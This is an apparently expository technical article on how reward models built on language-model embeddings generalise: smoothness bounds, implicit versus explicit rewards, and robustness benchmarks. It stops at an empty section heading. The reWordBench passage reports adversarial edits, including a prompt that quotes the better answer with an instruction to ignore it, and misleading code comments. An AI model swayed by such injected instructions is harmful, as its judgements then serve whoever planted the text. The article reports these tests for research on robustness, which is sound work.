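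In a high-dimensional space, it is hard to ensure that every point is close to a rated example. For every point in a ball of radius 1 to be within 0.1 of a rated example, we need at least 100 examples in two dimensions and at least 10^2048 in 2,048 dimensions. Real answers occupy only a small part of that space, which is presumably why reward models can still work.

The convergence bound for neural-network heads also shrinks more slowly in higher dimensions, as does the bound in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) on the true reward lost by acting on the fitted reward. A smoother true reward can compensate in theory. But with 2,048 dimensions and the clearest possible preferences, the true reward must be differentiable about 2,000 times for this second bound to shrink as the inverse cube root of the number of comparisons.

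### When close answers differ in quality

The distance bound assumes that the true reward is smooth in the embedding. Suppose instead that two answers have embeddings only a distance d apart, but their true rewards differ by g. A proxy with Lipschitz constant L can put a gap of at most Ld between them. It therefore misses at least g − Ld of the true gap. The missing amount has to come from its errors on the two answers, so on at least one of them

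error ≥ (g − Ld)/2

If a proxy reward has Lipschitz constant L = 2, and two answers are d = 0.1 apart in embedding space but differ in true reward by g = 1, the proxy's scores for them can differ by at most Ld = 0.2. At least one score must therefore be wrong by at least (g − Ld)/2 = 0.4. More data can't reduce this minimum, and adding a constant to all the scores only shifts error from one answer to the other.

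The proxy may still rank the two answers correctly. If it does, best-of-n with only these two candidates will pick the better one, however small the gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, though, the proxy would predict at most a 55 per cent chance that a rater prefers the better answer, when the real chance is 73 per cent. A gap of 0.2 is also small enough that another error, such as a modest bonus for length or a confident tone, could reverse the order.

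A steeper proxy could represent the full gap, but it would need a Lipschitz constant of at least g/d, which is 10 here. The true reward is that steep too, so the distance bound becomes ε + 20d. At a distance of 0.1 from a rated answer, the error could be more than 2, twice the gap the steeper proxy was meant to capture. A smooth proxy therefore helps only where the true reward is smooth in the same embedding. If it isn't, a smooth proxy must make some errors, and making it steeper loosens the error bound everywhere else.

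When two responses have the same embedding, the distance d between them is zero, and no reward head can give them different scores, however steep it is. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) illustrates this with responses described by two bits. If the embedding keeps only the first bit, every reward built on it gives the same score to responses that differ only in the second. Keeping both bits removes this error, but the finer distinctions can reveal cycles in people's combined preferences, which no set of scores can fit.

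### Measuring smoothness on known functions

Whether a true reward is smooth in a given embedding has to be measured. *Understanding LLM Embeddings for Regression* (Tang, Yang and Song, 2024) developed a way to measure smoothness on numerical tasks. Each input was a list of numbers or settings written as text, such as a batch size and a learning rate, and the target was a number that depended on them. A frozen language model turned the text into an embedding by averaging its output vectors over all tokens, and a small neural network predicted the target from that embedding. For comparison, the same kind of network predicted the target from ordinary features, which were the rescaled numbers and a separate column for each option of a categorical setting.

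It was not obvious that the embeddings would be smooth. A language model reads 1.234 and 1.567 as sequences of tokens, and most of those tokens differ even though the numbers are fairly close. To check, Tang and colleagues computed what they call a normalised Lipschitz factor distribution:

1. Shift and scale each coordinate of the embedding so that it has a mean of zero and a variance of one across the dataset. This stops a few large coordinates from dominating the distances.
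2. For each input, find the input with the nearest embedding. Divide the difference between their target values by the distance between their embeddings. The result is the Lipschitz factor for that pair.
3. Rescale the factors by the square root of the number of coordinates. After the first step, a vector with D coordinates has a typical length of √D, so without this correction longer embeddings would look smoother than they are.

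The factors form a distribution, and a representation is smoother for the task if more of them are close to zero. To compare the embedding with ordinary features, Tang and colleagues took the difference between the two average factors and divided it by their combined spread:

Z = (μ_ordinary − μ_embedding) / √(σ²_ordinary + σ²_embedding)

Here μ is the mean of a distribution and σ its standard deviation. A positive Z means that the embedding is smoother.

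The experiments used 23 synthetic functions from a standard benchmark for optimisation algorithms. One adds up the squares of its inputs, while others have many peaks and valleys. Each function took between 5 and 100 inputs, and the prediction experiments used 500 points per task. Prediction quality was measured by the rank correlation between predicted and true values. Across six language models and five input sizes, the correlation between Z and the embedding's advantage in prediction quality ranged from 0.60 to 0.88. The embedding usually predicted better where it was smoother than the ordinary features.

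Some of this correlation is built in, because a small Lipschitz factor means that an input and its nearest neighbour have similar values, which helps almost any network. The result still shows that smoothness matters more consistently than one might expect, given how much the models and functions varied. But Tang and colleagues measured typical steepness between neighbours, while a Lipschitz constant is a maximum. If 99 pairs have a factor of 1 and one pair has a factor of 50, the average is about 1.5 but the constant is at least 50, and an optimiser may well find that one pair.

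On most of the synthetic functions, predictions from the embeddings stayed about as good when the number of inputs grew, whereas predictions from ordinary features got much worse. Language understanding can't fully explain this, because embeddings from a model with random weights were robust in the same way, though less accurate.

Predictions also depended on the choice of vector and head. Using the last token's output gave the worst predictions of the three methods tried, and its performance usually fell as inputs were added. This is a reason for caution because reward models commonly use the last token, although a model that reads a long answer may store quite different information there. Boosted trees did better than a neural network on ordinary features but worse on T5 embeddings, for every function and model size.

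### Real tasks

The embeddings did less well on real tasks. Tang and colleagues used records from a Google system that tunes software and hardware. The four families of tasks were automated machine learning (AutoML), learning-rate schedules for image classifiers (Init2Winit), compiler settings for running language models (XLA) and chip design (L2DA). The table shows the percentage of tasks where each model's embeddings predicted better than ordinary features. The column headings give the average number of settings per task.

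| Embedding model | Init2Winit (4 settings) | L2DA (10 settings) | AutoML (29 settings) | XLA (35 settings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 6.7 | 2.7 | 30.7 | 17.2 |
| T5-XXL | 8.0 | 12.0 | 41.3 | 29.3 |
| Gemini Nano | 11.3 | 9.3 | 29.3 | 18.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 19.0 | 10.7 | 36.0 | 24.1 |

The embeddings outperformed ordinary features in 2.7 to 41.3 per cent of tasks, depending on the task family and the model, and were slightly worse on average. They did better in families with more settings, which fits the synthetic results. Larger T5 models did better than smaller ones, but size made no consistent difference among the Gemini models. Extra training data narrowed the gap, because a network trained on more examples depends less on how the inputs are arranged.

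These percentages show that an embedding can represent an input in detail without arranging inputs in the way a particular prediction needs. They aren't direct evidence against using embeddings to judge chatbot answers, because a list of compiler settings, unlike an essay, already has a sensible set of numerical features.

Tang and colleagues did not extend the smoothness analysis to the real tasks. The analysis requires arbitrarily close pairs of inputs, which can be generated from a formula but not from a fixed set of records. Preference datasets have the same problem, and their human labels add noise. Suppose two equally good answers have embeddings 0.01 apart, and rater noise makes their measured scores differ by 0.5. Their Lipschitz factor is then 50, entirely because of noise, and the same noise would give a closer pair an even larger factor.

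### Measurements on text quality and preferences

Geologists face a similar problem when they estimate ore from scattered drill samples, and one of their tools separates noise from real variation. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used this tool, the semivariogram, on prompts for a language model. They measured a prompt's quality by the accuracy it produced on a task. For pairs of prompts at about the same distance d in embedding space, the semivariogram is half the average squared difference in accuracy. They fitted it with the curve

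γ(d) = c₀ + c₁(1 − e^(−d/a))

The constant c₀ is the variation that remains between prompts with almost identical embeddings. Zhu and colleagues interpret it as measurement noise, though it would also include any real jump in quality over a tiny distance. Such jumps are plausible, since they cite earlier evidence that changes in formatting alone can greatly alter a prompt's accuracy. The constant c₁ is the variation that depends on distance. The range a sets how quickly similarity in accuracy fades with distance. Leaving out c₀, the curve implies a correlation of e^(−d/a) at distance d, which falls to about 0.37 when d = a.

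The prompts came from runs of several optimisation methods on three tasks: writing financial formulas in a formal language (Formula), carrying out jobs in everyday apps (AppWorld) and labelling financial terms (FiNER). The same embedding model produced all the vectors, which have 3,072 coordinates, and distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

| Task | Prompts | Range a | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 |
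|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 85 | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| AppWorld | 58 | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| FiNER | 96 | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

At a distance of 0.3, one prompt's accuracy still helps predict another's on FiNER but helps little on the other two tasks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a rule for telling one group of financial terms apart often helps with other groups. The embedding model was the same for all three tasks, so a developer can't describe it as smooth or rough without naming the quality to be predicted. The sample is fairly small and includes only prompts that an optimiser had kept among its best, so the ranges may differ for prompts in general.

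*Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) provides similar evidence from student work. It compared distances between embeddings of solutions with the scores that people gave the solutions. Nearby solutions tended to have somewhat more similar scores, but not similar enough to justify giving them the same mark. A small change in a symbol can make a derivation wrong, while two solutions that take different routes can both deserve full marks. Distances matched scores better when the text given to the embedding model explicitly described a solution's formulas, diagrams and structure instead of transcribing it literally. Subtracting the average embedding also seemed to help, plausibly because it removed what all answers to a problem have in common.

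Reward-model scores can show whether a learned reward is smooth, but testing whether people's preferences are smooth requires human judgements. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* tests a learned reward using 100 preferred and 100 rejected responses. At five layers of a language model, it compares the similarity of each pair's hidden states with the difference in their reward-model scores.

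Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, used votes from two online platforms where people write opinions and vote on each other's. They measured the cosine similarity between each participant's own statement and every statement that participant voted on. With all four embedding models they tested, approval rose steadily with similarity and was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the most similar fifth than in the least similar fifth. This suggests that preferences are, on average, somewhat smooth in ordinary embeddings.

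People who agree often use similar words, so an embedding that mostly represents wording can appear to represent opinions. To separate the two, Blair and colleagues had a language model write two versions of each participant statement they tested. One kept the opinion and changed the wording, and the other kept most of the wording and reversed the opinion. An embedding passed if it placed the version with the same opinion closer to the original. The best of the four models passed on 48.3 per cent of 875 examples, slightly worse than guessing, and the others passed on 26.7, 8.2 and 6.3 per cent. On real votes, the same four models had ranked statements correctly 58 to 65 per cent of the time.

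A smooth reward must give similar scores to texts with nearby embeddings, even if they express opposite opinions. In one example, a participant wanted something to be legal and religion kept out of politics. Changing two words reversed both opinions, but the new text still had a cosine similarity of 0.87 to the original. A paraphrase that kept both opinions had a similarity of only 0.82. For vectors of length 1, these similarities correspond to distances of 0.51 and 0.60. A reward with a Lipschitz constant of 1 could therefore differ by at most 0.51 between the opposite opinions, but by up to 0.60 between the matching ones.

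The frozen embedding nevertheless contained the information about opinion. Blair and colleagues used participants' votes on each topic to fit a linear map from the embedding to 20 numbers, and measured distance between those numbers. In the religion example, the similarity of the reversed statement fell from 0.87 to −0.74 and that of the paraphrase rose to 0.99. The maps passed the rewriting test 81.1 per cent of the time on average across topics, although their training data contained no rewritten statements. Replacing the linear map with a more flexible neural network lowered this to 66.5 per cent.

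Preferences about these topics seem to be smooth along a few directions of the embedding, but distance in the full space mixes those directions with many that describe wording. A good head would be steep along the few directions that matter and nearly flat along the rest. Its overall Lipschitz constant might be large, and penalising that constant would flatten the useful directions too. Another option is to train the embedding so that distances match differences in score, as *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) does with a Lipschitz penalty.

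## How a learned preference spreads to unseen responses

For a linear head on frozen embeddings, a short formula shows how much a rater's choice between two answers changes the score of a third. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the scores of two nearby answers can differ, but it doesn't determine this change. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to explain why some reward models generalise better than others to new wording.

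### What one comparison does to other scores

A Bradley-Terry training step adds a multiple of d, the chosen response's embedding minus the rejected one's, to the head's weights. The score of any other response, with embedding e, therefore changes by

Δr(e) = η g (e·d)

Here η is the step size and g is the probability the head currently assigns to the wrong choice. The unseen response's reward rises if its embedding has a larger dot product with the chosen embedding than with the rejected one. The response's wording affects this change only through its embedding.

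In the worked example with responses A to D, where d was (0.8, −0.8), the reward for a response at (0.3, 0.9) would have fallen by 0.24 in the first step, and the reward for one at (1, 1) would have stayed the same. D, at (3, 0), gained more than A because a dot product grows with the length of the vector. So the effect of a comparison doesn't fade with distance from the rated responses and can even increase.

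To choose between two unseen responses to the same prompt, we only need the gap between their scores, which changes by η g (e₁ − e₂)·d. Training on the rated pair helps if the two unseen responses differ in roughly the same direction as that pair.

If the embedding of a paraphrase is a distance δ from that of the chosen response, the changes in their scores differ by at most η g δ‖d‖. So if the language model puts paraphrases close together, a rater's choice changes their scores by almost the same amount as the original's, even if they share no words with it.

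The ranking can carry over to a translation even if its embedding is more distant. If translating into French adds the same vector to every embedding, that vector cancels out of e₁ − e₂, so the score gap between the French answers grows exactly as much as the gap between the English ones. The French scores as a group may still rise or fall relative to the English scores.

The score of unrelated text also changes unless its embedding is at right angles to d. Directions in a language model's embedding space are not random, so they can be further from right angles than two random directions in 2,048 dimensions, which have a typical cosine of about 0.02. If the chosen answer about wine stains was also the more confident one, d may include a direction for confidence, in which case a confident answer about tax will also score higher.

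The formula assumes that the embeddings stay fixed. Training the whole network adds terms that depend on the network's design. Razin and colleagues trained whole networks in their experiments, and the results still mostly matched the simpler formula's predictions.

### Rewards from a language model's own probabilities

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. The trained chatbot then defines an implicit reward for any response:

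r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π is the trained model, π₀ is the same model before training, and β is a positive constant. A response gets a high score if training made it more likely. By contrast, a reward from a head is called explicit.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that the implicit reward fitted the training data about as well as the explicit one but generalised less well, even though both kinds of reward can use the same language model, comparisons and loss. Across five settings that differed from the training data, they reported a mean drop in accuracy of 3 per cent and a maximum of 7 per cent. This matters in practice because some versions of DPO use the implicit reward to label new comparisons.

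A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose answers are one word long, the hidden states are fixed, and a rater prefers "yes" to "no". One training step changes the log-probabilities in these proportions:

| Answer | Probability before the step | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| yes (chosen) | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| sure | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| no (rejected) | 0.1 | −1.4 |
| never | 0.1 | −0.4 |

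"Sure" means the same as "yes" here, but it loses as much probability as "never" does. Probabilities must add up to 1, so when "yes" gains more than "no" loses, the total probability of the other words must fall by the difference. An explicit reward doesn't have this constraint, so the score for "sure" can rise along with the score for "yes" if the hidden states after the two words are similar.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a formula that sums over every pairing of a token in the unseen response with a token in the rated one. Each term is the dot product of the hidden states just before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2. The coefficient is positive if the tokens are identical. If they differ, it can be negative, most likely when each token would have been probable in the other's place. Synonyms tend to be probable in each other's place, so training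 on a chosen response can lower the implicit reward of its paraphrase.

### A theorem about unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues also prove that, in a simple case, an implicit reward learns nothing about new tokens. They assume that:

- The hidden states stay fixed, so training changes only the head or, for the implicit reward, the matrix that turns hidden states into token probabilities.
- Every training response is one token long.
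- Both kinds of reward are able to rank every training pair correctly.
- The test responses are single tokens that never appear as responses in the training data.

With a small enough step size, both rewards eventually rank all the training pairs correctly. On the test pairs, the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 50 per cent throughout training. The output matrix has a separate row of weights for each token, and training on a comparison between two one-token responses changes only those two tokens' rows. The rows for unseen tokens never change, so any two unseen tokens keep equal rewards, and the accuracy measure counts a tie as half right.

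The explicit reward can do better. As training continues, the direction of its weights approaches that of the max-margin separator, the shortest weight vector that scores the preferred response at least 1 higher than the rejected one in every training pair. The explicit reward eventually ranks correctly every test pair that this separator ranks correctly. That could be all of the test pairs or none, depending on the language model's hidden states, so the theorem does not guarantee that the explicit reward generalises.

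The one-token assumption is strong. A new paragraph of ordinary English consists mostly of tokens that also appear in the training responses, so what an implicit reward learned in training can still apply to it. Razin and colleagues also cite a proof by Im and Li that implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts when the possible responses stay the same.

### Paraphrased answers of agreement and disagreement

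To test the theory on real models, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether a language model agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that agree and four that disagree, and always labelled agreement as better. They trained both kinds of reward on 80 prompts, using four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They tested the trained rewards on those prompts and 40 new ones, with both the original answers and paraphrases.

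Both rewards ranked the original answers perfectly. The explicit reward also ranked the paraphrases perfectly, but the implicit reward was right only 2.2 per cent of the time on the training prompts and 1.9 per cent on the new ones. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so training had made the implicit reward favour the wrong paraphrases. Shared words may be part of the reason, since two of the four rejected training answers began with "My judgement" and both paraphrases that agreed began with "My response".

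This test was easy for the explicit reward. Razin and colleagues computed the max-margin separator from the language models' hidden states before any reward training. It ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly for models tuned to follow instructions, and about 97 per cent of them for the other models. A head on a frozen embedding would probably have done about as well. But agreement is a simple property, and the answers were only a few words long.

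An earlier explanation for the weakness of implicit rewards was that the same model has to learn both to write good responses and to recognise them. Razin and colleagues found that an implicit reward can recognise good answers without being able to write them. They used a puzzle in which a correct answer is a closed route through a network that visits every point once, which is much easier to check than to find. On new networks, the implicit reward told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 98.0 per cent for the explicit reward, although the implicit reward's language model produced no correct routes.

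### New wording, new languages and new subjects

The main experiment used six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained each kind of reward on 2,000 comparisons of general chatbot answers from the UltraFeedback dataset, and separately on 1,000 comparisons of solutions to maths problems from the RewardMATH dataset. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test answers and translate them into French and Spanish. They also used the maths and programming parts of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

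| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench maths | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
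| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench maths | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 74.0 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | 48.7 | 47.5 |

The explicit reward did better whenever the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. On the paraphrased UltraFeedback answers, it did better than the implicit reward in all three training runs of all six models. When the subject changed, the implicit reward usually did as well or better, and it scored 22 points higher on RewardBench maths after training on general chat. Razin and colleagues leave open why it does better there.

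The UltraFeedback results are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit reward's by 6.7. Translation lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by 9 to 11 points and the implicit reward's by only about 3. The explicit reward did better on reworded answers mainly because it was already 10.6 points ahead on the original ones. Razin and colleagues argue that this lead also comes from robustness to rewording, since ordinary test answers express familiar kinds of content in new words. That is plausible, but the explicit reward may instead have learned more from the 2,000 comparisons. The RewardMATH results separate the two explanations better, because both rewards scored about 97 per cent on the dataset's own test and only the explicit one kept that accuracy on the differently worded solutions in RewardBench.

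Training on maths did not help with general chat, where both rewards did slightly worse than guessing. This may be because the direction that separates right maths solutions from wrong ones is almost at right angles to the direction that separates good chat answers from bad ones. In that case, the formula for unseen responses implies that a comparison about maths hardly changes the ranking of chat answers.

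Other studies of translation also find that preferences carry over only partly between languages. *M-RewardBench* (2024) tested 25 reward models in 23 languages, and none fully matched its English judgements. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) scored translations of the same responses in ten languages and found that consistency varied considerably with the reward model and the prompt language. Better reward models were generally more consistent.

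*CroCo* (2026) uses a reward model trained on English preferences to rank responses in other languages, but it only compares responses in the same language. This restriction makes sense if translation shifts all the embeddings in a language together. The average and spread of the scores were similar across languages, but this doesn't show that a particular answer keeps its score or rank when translated.

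### Leading reward models under small changes

Explicit rewards look much less reliable in *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), which applies 28 kinds of change to the prompts and responses in RewardBench. Each change should preserve the meaning, or at least not alter which response is better. The paper tests seven explicit reward models that were among the best on RewardBench in December 2024, and four language models that compare two responses directly. The table gives the range of accuracy, in per cent, for the seven explicit reward models under some of the changes.

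| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Put quotation marks around the prompt and responses | 70.9–92.2 | 74.4–91.8 |
| Paraphrase the prompt and responses | 75.0–90.5 | 65.3–80.3 |
| Replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets | 75.0–90.5 | 50.8–62.7 |
| Swap the layouts of right and wrong maths answers | 55.3–98.2 | 52.8–94.9 |
| Add "bad" comments to correct code and "good" comments to faulty code | 69.5–96.3 | 10.4–56.1 |
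| Add the faulty code after the correct code, and the reverse | 69.5–96.3 | 12.8–50.0 |

Most of the results below 50 per cent came from changes designed to mislead, such as the false comments on code. When Wu and colleagues instead wrote "bad" after every line of both programs, six of the seven models stayed above 88 per cent. Ordinary paraphrasing reduced the seven models' accuracy by between 8 and 16 points, but never to below chance. The language models that compare responses directly lost similar amounts.

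Some of the loss from paraphrasing may be justified, because one language model rewrote both responses and could have removed real differences in clarity or style. Wu and colleagues also note that they can't strictly guarantee that the meaning stayed the same. The layout change is easier to interpret. In RewardBench's maths questions, every right answer appears in a box and every wrong answer follows a heading. Swapping these layouts lowered one leading model's score by 22.6 points, so the model must have relied partly on layout. The same pattern makes the 98.8 per cent in Razin and colleagues' maths experiment harder to interpret, because layout could also account for some of an explicit reward's accuracy there.

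The two sets of results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Razin and colleagues compared explicit and implicit rewards on the same reworded answers, while Wu and colleagues compared each reward model's performance before and after changing the text. An explicit reward can do better than an implicit one on paraphrased answers and still score many points lower on them than on the originals, as it did on UltraFeedback. Using a head instead of the model's own probabilities removes the direct competition between synonyms, but the head's output still depends on how far and in which direction rewording moves the embedding.

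If the head has a Lipschitz constant of 2, rewording that moves each response's embedding by 0.1 can change the gap between their scores by up to 0.4. That is enough to reverse any preference that the head predicted with a probability below about 60 per cent. Many pairs of good answers probably have scores this close.

The scores of two responses can also change a lot while their order stays the same. Wu and colleagues found that several edits changed scores substantially but barely affected accuracy. Such changes matter more for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n.

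*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in robotics. The study gave reward models recordings of real robots, with about nine wordings of each instruction, and had them score progress from 1 to 5. Scores counted as contradictory if the same recording got a 1 or 2 under one wording and a 4 or 5 under another. When the rewording changed an instruction from an action to a goal, or the reverse, general-purpose models gave contradictory scores on 16 to 61 per cent of recordings. Two smaller models trained specifically to judge robot progress did so on 9 and 11 per cent, so training on the right kind of judgement seems to have helped more than size. Among models with similar average error, those that gave contradictory scores more often also picked worse recordings in best-of-n selection.

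### Training paraphrases towards the same score

Wu and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding paraphrases to the training objective. Their training data gave each response y a human score s rather than a comparison, and they had a language model write a paraphrase ỹ of each response. For each prompt x, the loss was

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term keeps the reward close to the human score, and the second penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. Wu and colleagues mostly set α to 10, which gives the second term ten times the weight of the first.

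With a linear head on frozen embeddings, the second term would become α(w·(e − ẽ))². It would flatten the reward only along the directions in which paraphrasing moves the embedding, unlike a penalty on the overall Lipschitz constant. Wu and colleagues trained the whole network, so their model could also learn to move the embeddings of paraphrases closer together.

The table compares this model with one trained only on the human scores. It gives accuracy in per cent on each part of RewardBench, before and after the changes.

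| Part of RewardBench | Standard, before | Standard, after | With paraphrase term, before | With paraphrase term, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Maths and code | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

On both kinds of chat, the changes lowered the new model's accuracy by about half as many points as the standard model's. The new model was more accurate than the standard one on the changed questions in every category except safety, but 2 to 6 points less accurate on the original questions. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples, with the same human scores as the originals, also helped, but less.

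Surprisingly, much of the improvement was in handling changes other than paraphrasing. On difficult chat, the drop in accuracy caused by paraphrasing barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, and on maths and code it rose slightly. The largest reported gain was on a prompt that quotes the better answer, followed by an instruction to ignore it. This prompt cut the standard model's accuracy from 85.5 to 28.2 per cent. With α at 10, accuracy fell from 82.6 to 65.8 per cent, and with α at 20, from 80.2 to 72.0. Wu and colleagues do not explain why training on paraphrases helps so much here. Perhaps it reduces the model's reliance on exact word matches between the prompt and the response.

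Wu and colleagues then used each reward model to choose the best of 64 responses, and fine-tuned a chatbot on responses chosen this way. Two language-model judges preferred the results of the paraphrase-trained reward in up to 59 per cent of cases. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, so they repeated the comparison on pairs of nearly equal length. One judge still preferred the paraphrase-trained reward's best-of-64 choices 57 to 58 per cent of the time, but the other did so only 50 to 54 per cent. Choosing the best of 64 moves a policy by only about 3.2 units of KL divergence, so these tests put the reward under fairly light optimisation.

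## How the choice of embedding changes the reward

Two embeddings can contain the same information and still produce different rewards. For example, multiplying one coordinate by ten can be undone, so it loses no information, but a reward model trained on the rescaled embedding can rank two unrated responses in the opposite order.

### A change of scale

Suppose there is one comparison, and the chosen embedding minus the rejected one is d = (0.8, −0.8), as in the earlier worked example. The max-margin head (the shortest weight vector that puts the chosen response 1 ahead) is d/‖d‖², or (0.625, −0.625). If we multiply the second coordinate of every embedding by ten and refit the head, the difference becomes (0.8, −8) and the weights become roughly (0.012, −0.124). The new head reverses the ranking of two unrated responses, E and F.

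| Response | Original embedding | Score | Rescaled embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | (3, 1) | 1.25 | (3, 10) | −1.20 |
| F | (0.5, 0) | 0.31 | (0.5, 0) | 0.01 |

Both heads fit the rater's choice equally well. In the original units, each coordinate supplies half of the gap between the rated responses. After rescaling, the second coordinate supplies 99 per cent of it, because relying mostly on the larger coordinate produces the gap with the smallest weights. E has a high second coordinate, so its score falls sharply. Gradient descent from zero also reverses the order, since with one pair it too gives weights proportional to d.

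More data weakens the effect. Any linear function of the old vector is also a linear function of the new one, so with enough varied comparisons an unpenalised linear fit gives the same scores in either set of units. The geometry of the embedding affects only the parts of the reward that the comparisons don't determine, but a few thousand comparisons leave much of a reward over 2,048 coordinates undetermined. Changing a coordinate's units doesn't affect a boosted-tree head, because its thresholds change with the coordinate, though rotating the axes would change its scores.

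Real hidden states can have coordinates of very different sizes. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) normalised every coordinate before measuring similarity so that a few very large ones would not dominate it.

Developers can also rescale coordinates on purpose. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, measured how much each coordinate k helps, on average, to place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. The method multiplies each coordinate by a weight proportional to e^(a·vₖ), where vₖ is that average contribution and a larger a favours the helpful coordinates more strongly. In a test of picking the true paraphrase from three candidates full of negations and opposites, weights learned from only 200 examples raised the average score of eight embedding models from 59.2 to 73.7 per cent.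 The vectors already held the information, but cosine similarity gave it too little weight. Weights learned from simpler negations added only about 2.4 points on this test, so the right scale depends on the kind of edit.

### What embeddings blur

When two texts have close embeddings but very different quality, a smooth reward must be wrong about at least one of them. Negation is the best-known case. One of Cao's examples compares "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models put the negation closer to the original, and the ninth gave a tie. But over a larger set of close paraphrases, the models put the paraphrase closer 77 per cent of the time.

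An embedding can place a reversed instruction closer to the original than a faithful rewording, and *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) attributes much of this problem to shared words. A writer can reverse an instruction by changing one word, while a rewording may change nearly all of them. In Frias's texts, rewordings moved the embedding further than reversals in all 180 comparisons, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. When Frias matched the word overlap of reversals and rewordings, the reversals moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons. With overlap matched, the two best embedding models scored a rewording as more similar to the original than a reversal 79 to 90 per cent of the time. The samples were small, with ten pairs per group.

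Blair and colleagues did not match word overlap in their rewriting test, so shared wording may explain much of the low scores. The practical problem still remains, because a policy can easily write two responses that share most of their words but give opposite advice.

A fitted head may be able to detect negation even where similarity fails. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured how the text vector shifts when "not" is put before a concept, using a model that embeds images and captions together. The shift was 31 per cent as long as the embedding itself and pointed in fairly similar directions for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62.

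If "never" adds the same vector n to every text's embedding, a linear head with weights w changes every score by w·n. This constant shift preserves the ranking of the texts, but it also means the head can't raise the score of "never use a hot dryer" while lowering the score of "never use cold water", even if it has found the direction of n. Treating good and bad prohibitions differently would take a nonlinear head, or an embedding that already has a direction for sound advice.

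The problem is more severe in embeddings of sounds and their descriptions. For one of the two models in *The Sound of Absence* (2026), switching a description between affirming and negating a sound changed the text embedding only 12 per cent as much as replacing the sound with another. The embeddings were better at preserving which sounds a description mentioned than which one it ruled out.

Numbers are another weak point. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 financial questions, such as who owns over 15 per cent of a company, each with two answers that differ only in a number. An embedding model passed if the question's vector was closer to the correct answer than to the wrong one. Thirteen models averaged 54 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Accuracy also varied with the number's format. It was at chance for four-digit integers, while the best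 model reached 74 per cent on decimals such as 0.8. This is a test of similarity, so a head might still recover the numbers from the embedding. The regression experiments by Tang, Yang and Song depended on networks being able to do this.

Role reversals may be harder to recover. Denning and colleagues took 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" and compared their hidden states in four older language models of 110 million to 8 billion parameters. In every model, the reversed sentence "the author saved the lawyer" was closer to the original than "the author was saved by the lawyer", which means the same as the original. People judged the passive version to be closer. Swapping who owes money to whom in an answer about a tenancy dispute might therefore barely change its vector.

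Denning and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell from two hidden states whether two sentences assigned the same roles. Most were right less than 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50. A classifier that used the weights of a single attention head, a component that passes information between words, reached 79 per cent in one of the models. The network had computed the roles, but its hidden states did not represent them prominently. The low scores may understate what the hidden states contain. Swapping the two sentences reverses the sign of a linear function of the difference between their vectors, apart from its constant, but does not change whether their roles match.

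### Choosing a model, a layer and a vector

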